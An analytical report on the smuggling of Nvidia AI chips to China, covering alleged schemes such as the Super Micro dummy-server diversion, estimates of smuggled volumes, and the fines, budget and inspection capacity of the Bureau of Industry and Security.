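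Benlin Yuan, the second man, runs the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. He allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics firm and agreed that the inspectors should not mention China. When the authorities detained some of the goods, he allegedly helped work out a story to get them released. Both men pleaded not guilty and were facing a jury trial in Houston in March 2026, according to The Wire China. The Justice Department announced the case on the day Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China, so some of the smuggled chips were a model that Chinese companies might soon be able to buy legally.

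In the smaller Florida case, prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 with using a Tampa company, Janford Realtor, as a front, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Despite its name, the company had never taken part in a property deal. One defendant, who ran an electronics company in Alabama, allegedly supplied the chips. Prosecutors accuse the group of sending 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one containing ten supercomputers with H100s and the other containing 50 H200s.

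The FBI arrested Greg Lui in California on 1 October 2026. Lui owns EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) values the servers he allegedly smuggled to China at more than $300 million. Prosecutors say he and others bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024, named acceptable buyers on false documents, and sent the goods through Malaysia and Singapore. An FBI official also said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, a claim the rest of the announcement does not make.

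Kovar (2026) reported in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that, according to the indictment, two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. These payments might have exposed Lui, because shipping companies normally move servers for others and have little use for so many of their own. In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for $7.6 million and had them shipped to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged accomplice later told an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

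Sellers sometimes catch these schemes. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, Zheng, Kelly and English, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China through Thailand, as reported in NTD's *Chinese National and 2 US Citizens Charged* (2026). The three allegedly tried to order 750 servers, 600 of which contained restricted chips, for about $170 million in the names of Thai companies. The purchases appeared to collapse by February 2024. Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro had tipped off the authorities, according to The Daily Signal. But prosecutors say one of Super Micro's founders was starting a far larger scheme of his own in 2024.

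### One scheme from order to delivery

On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men linked to Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, senior executive and director. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was general manager of its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The account below comes mainly from the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* and remains an allegation except where Sun's guilty plea covers it.

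The scheme began with brokers who had customers in China. Liaw and Chang worked with the brokers and told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro as if Company-1 would use them itself. Super Micro's compliance team had to approve the sales, so the defendants and the executives gave it false records showing Company-1 as the end user.

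This was Super Micro's first chance to notice a problem. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and servers like these use a lot of electricity. One with eight H100s can draw around 10 kilowatts, so a couple of thousand would need about 20 megawatts before cooling. Super Micro could have asked Company-1 for its power contract without tracking the servers. But a compliance officer who asked awkward questions about such a large customer would have been holding up sales that one of Super Micro's founders wanted.

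Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them from there to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A customs officer checking these shipments would have seen a well-known manufacturer supplying a named customer.

Company-1 then had a logistics firm move the servers from Super Micro's packaging into unmarked boxes and send them to China. The logistics firm's staff handled the servers and knew where they were going, so they were better placed than anyone in California to see what was happening. Customs officers in the transit country could also have noticed, but only if they opened a box and recognised the servers.

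The defendants used encrypted messaging apps to discuss quantities, Chinese delivery addresses and ways to deceive the compliance team. The pace increased in the spring of 2025, when they allegedly diverted servers worth at least $510 million to China between late April and mid-May.

Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025. By then the real servers were gone, so the defendants allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers and that one auditor was allegedly away at the time, staying with a buyer.

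The auditors could have plugged in a few machines to see whether they worked, which counting boxes and serial numbers doesn't show. They might also have asked why a company would spend so much on servers and leave them in a warehouse, since AI hardware loses value quickly as newer chips appear. The location checks that Congress is considering would have been harder to pass with dummy servers, because a dummy has no chip to respond to a message.

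The Commerce Department came to inspect in December 2025. The day before, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them onto dummies and their boxes. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered questions.

End-use checks usually take place after the goods have left. The Bureau of Industry and Security carried out 1,840 checks across all dual-use goods in fiscal year 2025, and only 54 took place before it decided on a licence, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

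Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). He admitted four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and agreed to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York until his sentencing in September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang is still at large in Taiwan. Super Micro is not a defendant, and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

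This case differs from the ones chip companies prefer to discuss because a founder allegedly played a role. If prosecutors are right, people in Super Micro's sales operation knew exactly where the servers were going, and the company's own compliance team was among those deceived. The chip companies' argument that a seller cannot know where its products go after the first customer would then not apply here.

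### What the prosecuted figures count

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) adds up four of these cases to reach roughly $974 million. The total mixes different measures: $510 million of servers that allegedly reached China, $300 million that Lui allegedly smuggled, $160 million that Hsu's group exported or tried to export, and $3.89 million in payments to the Florida defendants.

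| Case | Main figure | What it counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global (Texas) | At least $160 million | Exports and attempted exports | Guilty pleas |
| Ho and three others (Florida) | 400 A100s | Completed exports, leaving out two blocked shipments | Charged November 2025 |
| Liaw, Chang and Sun (New York) | $2.5 billion | Everything Company-1 bought | Sun pleaded guilty, Liaw not guilty; Chang at large |
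| Same case | At least $510 million | Servers diverted in a few weeks of 2025 | As above |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | About $170 million | Orders that fell through | Charged March 2026 |
| Lui (California) | More than $300 million | Servers allegedly smuggled | Arrested October 2026 |

The Super Micro figure causes the most confusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the defendants conspired to export $2.5 billion of servers to China and calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. But $2.5 billion is the value of Company-1's purchases. In its announcement, the Justice Department specifically traces only $510 million to China, though its use of "at least" and "alone" implies that there was more.

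The August audit gives a rough idea of how much more. Lui's 27 servers cost about $280,000 each, and servers with newer Blackwell chips can cost around $500,000. If all 2,107 servers the auditors counted were dummies standing in for real ones, the missing servers were worth roughly $600 million to $1 billion. The total could be higher, because Company-1 may have had servers elsewhere.

In the Texas case, the chips that reached China and Hong Kong were probably worth well below $160 million. Hsu and Hao Global bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of chips but paid only $53 million, according to Covering Katy, and the authorities seized more than $50 million of chips in the wider operation. The $170 million in the Thai case seems to have bought nothing.

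The value of prosecuted smuggling can't be a total, because it leaves out smugglers who have not been caught. It also lags by years. Prosecutors charged Lui in September 2026 over sales made in 2023 and 2024, so a scheme that started this autumn might not appear in court until 2028 or later. The number of cases also depends on how hard investigators look. BIS counted 162 indictments for all kinds of export crime in 2025, up from 112 in 2024, but these counts are a better measure of its agents' workload than of the amount of smuggling.

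The sum is also not a safe minimum for the chips that reached China, because several of these figures include failed or blocked deals and most of the charges are unproved. A court has already excluded key evidence in one of the five cases that EconoTimes reviewed. Guilty pleas strengthen part of the evidence. Sun's plea makes it hard to argue that the Super Micro scheme did not exist, though it does not settle whether Liaw is guilty or how much was involved.

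### Press investigations

Journalists can report on sales long before a case reaches court, but they often depend on sources they cannot name. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after Trump tightened controls that spring. It based the figure on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. The most popular chip was the B200, a Blackwell model that Nvidia could not lawfully sell in China.

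Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of diversion, and that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense because Nvidia would not service them. The lack of service gives buyers a reason to hesitate, but it does not refute the evidence of a sales contract. Jensen Huang has since conceded under oath that smuggling happens.

The indictment of Liaw and the others now offers some support for the newspaper's figure. The weeks in which they allegedly diverted $510 million of servers fall in or close to the same three months. If the allegation is true, this one group could account for about half of the $1 billion. Adding the two figures together may well count some of the same servers twice.

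The reports about DeepSeek are harder to assess. Reuters's February story relied on one unnamed official and did not explain how the company had obtained Blackwell chips. The Information had published a possible explanation in December 2025. It reported that smugglers installed the chips in data centres in countries where they were legal, let the suppliers inspect them, then took the servers apart and shipped the pieces to China.

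Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate such "phantom data centers" and called that kind of smuggling "far-fetched", though it promised to follow up any tip. Prosecutors allege that Sun was in a warehouse with his hair dryer the following week. Company-1 allegedly showed inspectors fake servers, whereas the phantom data center method involves moving real ones after the inspection. Still, the indictment makes it much harder to dismiss the idea that smugglers would stage an elaborate deception for inspectors. It is not evidence that DeepSeek received any of the chips.

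A more recent CBS News investigation found that some American companies with Chinese owners had bought advanced chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A sale within the United States needs no export licence, so these buyers avoided scrutiny at the first step, much as Hao Global did in Texas. This practice may not be smuggling, however. Renting out computing power abroad was generally legal before the November 2026 rule, and whether a later sale was legal depended on the buyer and where the chips went next.

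The same doubt applies to the 17,544 chips that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia. Journalists can use trade records to show that chips arrived in a country, but they usually need an insider or an inspection to show that the chips left.

### Estimates of the total

Researchers have tried to estimate the total trade, including undetected smuggling. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the best-known attempt. It estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

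The top of the range is at least ten times the bottom because the evidence is fragmentary. Much of it consists of press reports about individual deals, and a researcher has to judge how many of those reports are true, how many describe the same chips and how many other deals went unreported. A small change in the last assumption changes the estimate a lot, so the median is best read as a central guess.

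The later evidence makes the bottom of the range look too low for a normal year. The different claims convert into roughly the following numbers of chips, assuming eight chips per server and a price of $280,000 to $500,000 per server.

| Claim | Value | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Lui's alleged smuggling, 2023–24 | $300 million | 5,000 to 9,000 |
| Alleged Super Micro diversion, a few weeks of 2025 | $510 million | 8,000 to 15,000 |
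| *Financial Times* figure, three months of 2025 | $1 billion | 16,000 to 29,000 |
| All of Company-1's purchases, 2024–25 | $2.5 billion | 40,000 to 71,000 |

If the New York charges are accurate, one scheme moved about as many chips in a few weeks as CNAS's low estimate for all of China in a year. At the rate the *Financial Times* reported, smuggling would total between 64,000 and 114,000 chips a year, though this conversion from value to chips is crude because prices vary a good deal with the chip and black-market conditions. That range is below the CNAS median but of the same order, and the newspaper described its figure as a minimum. It therefore seems likely that tens of thousands of chips a year were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, and quite possibly more than 100,000.

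The importance of smuggling depends on what other chips China could get. In mid-2024 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected Nvidia to deliver more than a million H20s to China that year, all legally. An H20 is estimated to be one-sixth as powerful as an H200, so 140,000 smuggled chips of the H100 or H200 class would provide about as much processing power as 840,000 H20s. Smuggled chips would then have supplied nearly half of the combined processing power of the legal H20s and the smuggled chips. If 10,000 chips were smuggled, their share would be about 6%.

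Both percentages are probably too high, because some smuggled chips were weaker A100s and because the comparison leaves out chips that China already owned, chips it rented abroad and chips made by Huawei. The TSMC components that Bill Huizenga says Huawei obtained were enough for about 1.5 million processors. That is several times most estimates of the number of smuggled Nvidia chips, though each Huawei processor was less powerful than an H100.

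A count of chips also understates how much smuggling adds to China's capacity to train models. The H20 is reasonably good at running models but weak at training them, so a Chinese developer that wanted to train a leading model had a strong reason to look for smuggled chips even when H20s were plentiful. A cluster of 10,000 Blackwells would be a small part of China's total supply but very valuable to a single company.

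The 2024 estimates may not hold for late 2026. Nvidia's licensed sales of Hopper chips gave some buyers in China an alternative to the black market until the company stopped shipping them that autumn. Blackwell chips have never been legal there, so demand for smuggled ones has probably held up better.

### How other governments are changing the routes

In most of the cases, the goods go to a country where the sale looks ordinary, and someone sends them on to China from there. In a Los Angeles case, shipments marked for Malaysia or Singapore had paperwork that appeared valid when they left, because neither destination required a licence at the time, according to EconoTimes. The key step, sending the goods on to China, happened abroad, where local law might not have prohibited it.

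Singapore and Malaysia have begun to act against smuggling. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of deceiving server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment. Its law minister said the case involved about $390 million of servers. Because it was a fraud charge, Singapore could bring it without enforcing American export rules. In July, Malaysia announced that anyone exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips would need a permit.

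Prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted nine people on 24 August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers containing B300s, another Blackwell model, entered China. At eight chips each, those 74 servers would hold about 590 chips. The case is much smaller than the American ones, but it involves some of Nvidia's most powerful hardware and apparently reached court quickly.

Taiwan also plans to put AI servers and the latest chips on its list of controlled exports. Smugglers would then face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Economics minister Kung Ming-hsin linked the change to commitments in a trade deal with Washington that cut US tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%.

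Taiwan matters more to chip smuggling than the size of its own black market suggests, because many AI servers pass through the island, including those that Super Micro sent to Company-1, and some of the people who arrange sales live there. American prosecutors have not been able to bring Chang to court. Under the planned controls, Taiwan could itself prosecute someone in his position for shipments made after they take effect, without having to prove that he also forged a document or deceived a supplier. The prison term would be the main deterrent, because the fine is about a third of what Lui allegedly paid for a single server.

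## Whether fines reach the smugglers

The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Government Signals Intent to Increase Enforcement of U.S. Export Controls* (2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told exporters at BIS's annual conference in March 2025 to expect a "dramatic" increase in enforcement, including larger fines. Export Compliance Daily's *Expect 'Dramatic Increase' in Export Penalties, Commerce Secretary Says* (2025) adds that he planned to put export-control commitments into trade deals. Judging by the sums BIS reports, he kept his promise on fines, but most of the money came from a few large cases, none of them about AI chips.

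### Where the money came from

The Bureau of Industry and Security's annual report to Congress gives totals for calendar years and for fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025).

| | Calendar 2024 | Calendar 2025 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | $10 million | $108 million | $108.1 million |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $6 million | $216 million | $170.8 million |
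| Total | $16 million | $324 million | $278.8 million |
| Indictments | 112 | 162 | not given |

Courts imposed two-thirds of the $324 million in penalties, in criminal cases that BIS agents helped to investigate, though BIS describes the whole amount as penalties it imposed.

The report lists individual cases only for the fiscal year. BIS imposed ten civil fines for export violations that year, and one of them, against the chip-design software company Cadence Design Systems, made up $95.3 million of the $108.1 million total. Without Cadence, the calendar-year civil total would have risen only from about $10 million to about $13 million.

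Criminal fines and forfeitures were just as concentrated. Cadence paid $78.5 million of the $84 million in fines. One man accounted for $70.2 million of the $81.5 million in forfeitures, in a case about helicopter parts sent to the Philippines. His crimes included aircraft fraud and employing mechanics without certificates. Cadence and the helicopter case produced about 89% of the fiscal-year total.

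The fiscal-year and calendar-year totals for civil fines in 2025 are suspiciously close. Four of the ten fines, together worth $4.4 million, date from late 2024, so they count toward fiscal 2025 but not calendar 2025. Either BIS imposed about $4 million in new fines in the last three months of 2025, despite a 43-day government shutdown, or it used the fiscal-year figure for both totals.

BIS also counts fines at face value, including money the government may never collect. It suspended about $47.7 million, half of Cadence's civil fine, until the company paid its criminal penalty. Cadence's civil and criminal fines add up to about $174 million, but Miller & Chevalier put its combined penalties and forfeitures at $140 million. An article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings, attributes $95 million of the $140 million to BIS. This leaves about $45 million for the Justice Department,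 much less than the criminal fine in BIS's table. The annual total therefore probably counts some of Cadence's money twice.

BIS gave smaller companies similar relief. It suspended $1.5 million of a $3.3 million fine on Integra Technologies, which had sold transistors that ended up in Russia. It also let another company count a Treasury penalty towards its fine. After these deductions, the ten civil fines may have brought in only about $59 million.

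The rise in indictments is better evidence of a general increase, because no single company can account for it. Fines also kept growing in 2026. BIS fined the machine maker Applied Materials $252.5 million in February and the German engineering group Bosch about $36 million in June, together more than twice the previous year's civil total. In its September 2026 analysis, CSIS noted that pending bills could raise penalties further. According to Newsroom America, CSIS also found that fines have tripled recent averages. One fine the size of Applied Materials' can easily triple an average, because the total in an ordinary year is so small.

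### Applied Materials

Peters's best example of a fine that reached the legal ceiling is also a good example of the kind of company that BIS fines.

The case concerned ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon wafers to change how the silicon conducts electricity. Applied Materials had been selling the machines to SMIC, a large Chinese chip manufacturer, when BIS put SMIC and six of its subsidiaries on the Entity List in December 2020, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026).

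Applied Materials moved the last stage of production to a subsidiary in South Korea. It began building each machine in the United States, then shipped the unfinished machine and its parts to the subsidiary, which assembled and tested the machine and sent it to SMIC. BIS counted 56 unlicensed reexports or attempted reexports by this route between November 2020 and July 2022, worth about $126 million in total.

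The company thought it didn't need one. It considered the work in Korea a "substantial transformation" that made the implanters foreign products, which might then have contained too little American content for US rules to apply. Customs officials use that test to decide where an import comes from, but Miller & Chevalier point out that it does not appear in the EAR.

BIS replied that a machine begun in the United States doesn't become foreign because someone finishes it abroad with parts that also came from there. ArentFox Schiff notes few exceptions. Two pieces went directly from Singapore to China for installation at the customer's site, and a handful of other parts may sometimes have reached Korea from elsewhere. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana, BIS also found that the company had adopted the process solely to supply SMIC and avoid the licensing rules.

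Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a "misunderstanding" of how the regulations applied. Arnold & Porter report that BIS cited evidence of active evasion after an "is-informed" letter in 2020. Both accounts could be true, because a company that wants to keep a customer may look for a way round a rule, and its compliance staff may believe they have found a legal one. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission both closed their investigations without action. Prosecutors would have had to prove that the company broke the law wilfully, which is difficult when the defendant had even a weak legal theory.

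Applied Materials' fine was twice the value of the shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer worked for the company. Applied Materials also had to carry out two audits of its China-related equipment sales and certify the results. BIS imposed a three-year denial of export privileges but suspended it, so the ban takes effect only if the company fails to pay or breaks the other terms. Because the company depends on foreign customers, the ban would hurt it far more than the fine.

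If Self's bill had applied, the maximum fine would have been about $505 million. Applied Materials sells more than $25 billion of goods and services a year, so the actual fine was about 1% of annual sales, and the maximum under the bill would have been about 2%. Neither would endanger the company. But the actual fine was enough to turn the SMIC sales into a large loss, and a manager who had expected to pay it would not have made those sales.

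### Cadence, Exyte and Bosch

Cadence sold chip-design tools worth about $45 million to a Chinese military university that was buying under an alias. BIS said the company had "reason to know" who its customer was. Cadence made some of the exports, to a related organisation, after its own lawyers had spotted the connection and worked to drop the university as a customer. This was more serious than misreading customs law, and Cadence pleaded guilty to a crime.

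The engineering company Exyte paid $1.5 million in a settlement. According to an order from the Bureau of Industry and Security, its compliance programme had not properly covered the use of a local distributor in China to deliver goods to a customer on the Entity List. Exyte admitted the violations as part of the settlement, but the admission does not show whether it had reported them first.

Bosch reported its own violations. *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales* (Morales, 2026) puts its sales to Huawei at $72 million between 2020 and 2024. Two German subsidiaries made sensors and automotive software using equipment based on American technology, and a 2020 rule required a US licence to supply such products to Huawei. BIS blamed a small compliance team that lacked the expertise to deal with the new rule.

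Self-disclosure probably reduced Bosch's penalty. The maximum civil fine was about $144 million, four times what Bosch paid. The Justice Department also declined to prosecute, citing the disclosure and the company's cooperation. Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reports that Bosch was the first company to benefit from a new policy on such cases. Miller & Chevalier's accounts of Cadence and Applied Materials mention no self-disclosure.

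The Bosch case also suggests how a higher maximum fine might affect companies that come forward. Self's bill would have doubled Bosch's fine to $72 million if BIS had still set it at a quarter of the maximum, but would not have changed it if BIS had still set it at half the value of the sales. Companies deciding whether to report themselves would want to know which method BIS would use.

### How often the ceiling matters

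Of these companies, only Applied Materials received a fine that BIS describes as the statutory maximum. Other recent fines vary greatly relative to the value of the goods.

| Company | Goods and buyer | Value | Civil fine | Fine divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Chipmaking machines for SMIC | $126 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 |
| Cadence | Design tools for a Chinese military university | $45.3 million | $95.3 million | 2.1 |
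| Bosch | Sensors and software for Huawei | $72 million | $36 million | 0.5 |
| GlobalFoundries | Silicon wafers for a listed Chinese company | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 0.03 |
| Integra Technologies | Transistors for Russian users | $6.7 million | $3.3 million | 0.5 |
| Haas Automation | Machine parts for listed buyers in Russia and China | $29,254 | $1.5 million | 51 |

The flat sum sets the ceiling for small violations, so Cadence, which BIS charged with 61 violations, could owe slightly more than twice the total value. The flat sum matters even more for Haas, whose 42 violations involved tiny shipments.

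In the last months of the Biden administration, GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer, paid a settlement of about 3% of the value of the wafers at issue. The law allowed a fine of at least $34 million. BIS was also lenient in September 2025, when it fined Hallewell Ventures $374,474 for sending a business jet from the Maldives to Russia without a licence. That was the flat sum, but the law would have allowed a much larger fine based on the jet's value, since such jets sell for tens of millions of dollars.

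BIS may have had good reasons for each of these decisions, such as a company's cooperation or its ability to pay. But in most of these cases it could have asked for more, which weakens Peters's claim that the law is what keeps fines too low. His best answer is that a higher maximum would give the bureau more leverage in every negotiation, because a company deciding whether to settle has to consider the worst penalty it could face if it refuses. That could raise even fines that fall well below the maximum.

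### What a higher ceiling would change for smugglers

The companies in the table have known addresses, assets within reach of American courts and businesses to protect, so BIS can fine them and expect to be paid. The accused chip smugglers used brokers, false labels and front companies, one of which was run from a vacant office suite.

Greg Lui, a California reseller, is accused of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million. If BIS brought a civil case over the whole amount, the maximum fine today would be at least $600 million, and Self's bill would raise it to at least $1.2 billion. Few people could pay either amount, so a smuggler who already expects to go bankrupt under the present law would have no more to lose under the bill.

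A smuggler who can't pay a fine can still go to prison and forfeit seized goods. BIS reported 705 detentions of goods and 232 seizures in fiscal year 2025, though it doesn't say how many involved chips. In the Texas chip investigation, authorities seized goods worth more than $50 million.

However, actual penalties can be much lighter than the maximum. One defendant in BIS's list of convictions for fiscal year 2025 got four months in prison and a $5,000 fine for sending chipmaking equipment to a listed Chinese company. Another got five years' probation for sending analytical instruments to listed Chinese organisations. In March 2025 Cleary Gottlieb noted that a company owner who had pleaded guilty over accelerometers for China faced up to 20 years in prison. The defendant in what appears to be the same case received two years' probation and forfeited $10,000.

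These cases are only a rough guide, because none of the convictions on the list was for smuggling AI chips and the cases probably involved far less money than the chip prosecutions. Alan Hao Hsu faces up to ten years in Texas and the Super Micro defendants face up to 20, so their sentences could be much heavier. But if judges treat chip smugglers as leniently as they treated some earlier exporters, prosecutors would gain more from tougher sentencing than from a higher maximum civil penalty.

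Denying export privileges has the same limits as a fine. A denial order could ruin Applied Materials, but someone who planned to break the law can set up another company under a friend's name. In fiscal year 2025, BIS issued 29 such orders against people already convicted of crimes, mostly smuggling guns or ammunition.

A higher maximum fine could still affect smuggling indirectly, through the established companies that smugglers buy from. A distributor that ignores warning signs on a $50 million order now risks a $100 million civil fine, and under the bill it would risk $200 million. The larger risk might lead it to ask for proof that the buyer has a data centre with enough power for the servers. This is the best case for Self's bill as a measure against chip smuggling, but it depends on whether BIS can show that the distributor had "knowledge" of the diversion in the legal sense.

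The Chinese companies that pay for smuggled chips are the hardest to punish. They have the most money, but American courts can't reach most of it, and a seller's fine costs them nothing unless the seller raises its prices to cover the risk.

### The missing fine for AI chips

None of the ten civil fines in BIS's fiscal 2025 list was for AI chips. The closest was a $4.25 million fine on Alpha and Omega Semiconductor for sending Huawei about 1,650 power controllers and related parts. Miller & Chevalier's selection of major cases, which runs to the end of June 2026, also includes no civil fine for diverting AI chips.

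TSMC could be the first big exception. In October 2024 it told the American and Taiwanese authorities that one type of chip it had made for a customer might have reached a restricted organisation. Six months later, The Japan Times (2025) carried a Reuters report that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo, the designer whose order had apparently supplied Huawei. Cao (2025) noted in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* that it was unclear how or when the case would end.

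The TSMC case was still unresolved in February 2026, when Bill Huizenga complained about the delay at the subcommittee hearing, and no settlement appears to have been reached by early December. A fine of $1 billion would be more than three times the $300 million that Seagate paid in 2023. If the fine were twice the value of the goods, TSMC's sales to Sophgo would have been worth at least $500 million.

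TSMC says it has cooperated since it notified the authorities. But it may get less credit for coming forward if the blog's tip to BIS that Huizenga described came before that notice.

Even a very large fine on TSMC would punish a company that says it was deceived. Huawei, which got the chips, was already on the Entity List, and Sophgo would pay nothing. The fine could still help by making other chip manufacturers check who is behind an order. TSMC is also large enough to pay, which makes it a much better target for a civil case than a front company.

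### Size or certainty

Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Most of that research concerns individuals who commit ordinary crimes, and there is less evidence on companies. A large company has lawyers who can compare a possible fine with the profit from a sale, so it may respond more to a higher maximum fine than a burglar would to a longer sentence. A practitioner quoted by Kharon, which sells compliance research, likewise said that "big companies are not going to pay much attention to small penalties".

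Companies can only weigh a fine against a sale if they realise that the sale may be illegal. In April 2023, BIS fined Seagate $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei in breach of the same 2020 rule that Bosch was later caught breaking. Despite this very public warning, Bosch, a well-resourced company, continued its illegal sales for at least eight months, into 2024, apparently because its staff did not understand that the rule applied to them. The Seagate case may eventually have prompted Bosch to look at its own business, but training would have helped it more than a higher maximum fine.

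Punishment also comes slowly. Applied Materials made its last illegal shipment in July 2022 and settled three and a half years later. An executive whose bonus depends on this year's sales may have left by the time the company pays. BIS mentioned in its announcement that the people responsible had been dismissed or had left. Losing their job may deter such an executive more than another $250 million in fines for the company.

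BIS publishes no estimate of how many violations go undetected, so nobody can tell from its figures whether the larger fines of 2025 and 2026 reduced smuggling. So far, the rise in civil fines seems to come more from a few very large cases than from BIS catching more offenders. Chip smugglers may have become less likely to be punished. Dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, according to a CBS News report excerpted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). If so, they stalled in the same year that BIS reported what it called an 18-fold increase in penalties.

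## Whether enforcement lacked money or was held back

Investigations into Nvidia chips might have stalled in 2025 for two reasons. Peters and his superior, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in 2026 that Export Enforcement had too few people for the work. Insiders later told reporters that Commerce leaders held the investigations back. Both could be true, but the remedies differ, because more agents would do little for a case their superiors wanted to drop.

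### The budget

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had about $191 million in fiscal year 2025, of which $87 million went to Export Enforcement. The rest paid for licensing, rule-writing and some work unrelated to smuggling, including Section 232 investigations, which often lead to tariffs. In its annual report, BIS said it had opened more of these investigations than under any previous administration.

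For fiscal 2026 the administration asked Congress to increase the bureau's budget by 77%. Peters wrote that the request included a 123% increase for Export Enforcement, which would have given his office about $194 million, slightly more than the whole bureau had in 2025. Congress raised the bureau's budget by 23%, to about $235 million. Peters thanked the committee for the increase but wrote that his resources were still "spread thin".

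According to Legis1, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July 2026 that his enforcement unit was "overburdened" and defended a request for another $215 million, which would bring the bureau's budget to $450 million in fiscal 2027. He said this would let him hire more than 300 enforcement officers. The increase is roughly $700,000 per officer, so much of it would presumably pay for other things. Congress does not appear to have settled the request by early December, two months into the fiscal year.

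The bureau's agents also have to divide their time between chips and everything else it polices. The first two months of cases on its list of fiscal 2025 convictions include guns sent to Mexico, a stolen-vehicle operation, aircraft for drug smugglers and toxins sent to China. Peters could move agents from guns to chips without a bigger budget, but that would weaken enforcement against gun smugglers.

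### The inspectors' workload

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, and its export control officers abroad carried out about 88% of them. Sydney Kamlager-Dove said there were 11 of these officers. If she was right and the number stayed the same all year, each officer averaged about 147 checks, or one every day and a half worked, and had six or seven countries to cover.

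An officer working at that pace can confirm that a machine tool is in the right workshop, but would struggle to inspect a large data centre. In the Super Micro case, the company's auditors recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's storage sites. An inspector who spent one minute on each would need 35 hours, and testing whether a server works takes longer than that.

The bureau makes few visits before it grants a licence. It processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025 and made 54 pre-licence checks in the fiscal year, or roughly one check for every 565 applications.

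BIS does not say in its summary how many of the checks concerned AI chips, how many took place in China or how many found something wrong. The total presumably also includes visits at which smugglers fooled the inspector. The December 2025 visit to the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case would look like any other in a table of completed checks.

More officers would not solve every problem, because in China the commerce ministry has to agree to each visit and arrange it. Lawmakers have questioned BIS about delayed checks there. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a foreign government holds up a check on a company for 60 days, BIS can put that company on its list of unverified buyers. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List. That threat is credible only if BIS is willing to list Chinese companies, and by the time Kessler testified, it had not listed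 one for about eight months.

These delays matter more now that BIS licenses H200 sales to buyers in China. But most of the prosecuted smuggling went through Southeast Asia and other places outside China, where an extra officer would probably be more useful than in China.

A House bill, H.R. 4505, would increase the number of officers abroad. An amendment with the same aim never reached a floor vote when the House passed its defence bill in July. If the number of officers doubled from 11 to 22 and the total number of checks stayed the same, each officer would make about 74 checks a year and have time for longer visits. Foreign governments could also do some of the work. BIS reports that new trade agreements require several countries to coordinate with the United States on export enforcement.

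### Whether the bureau pays for itself

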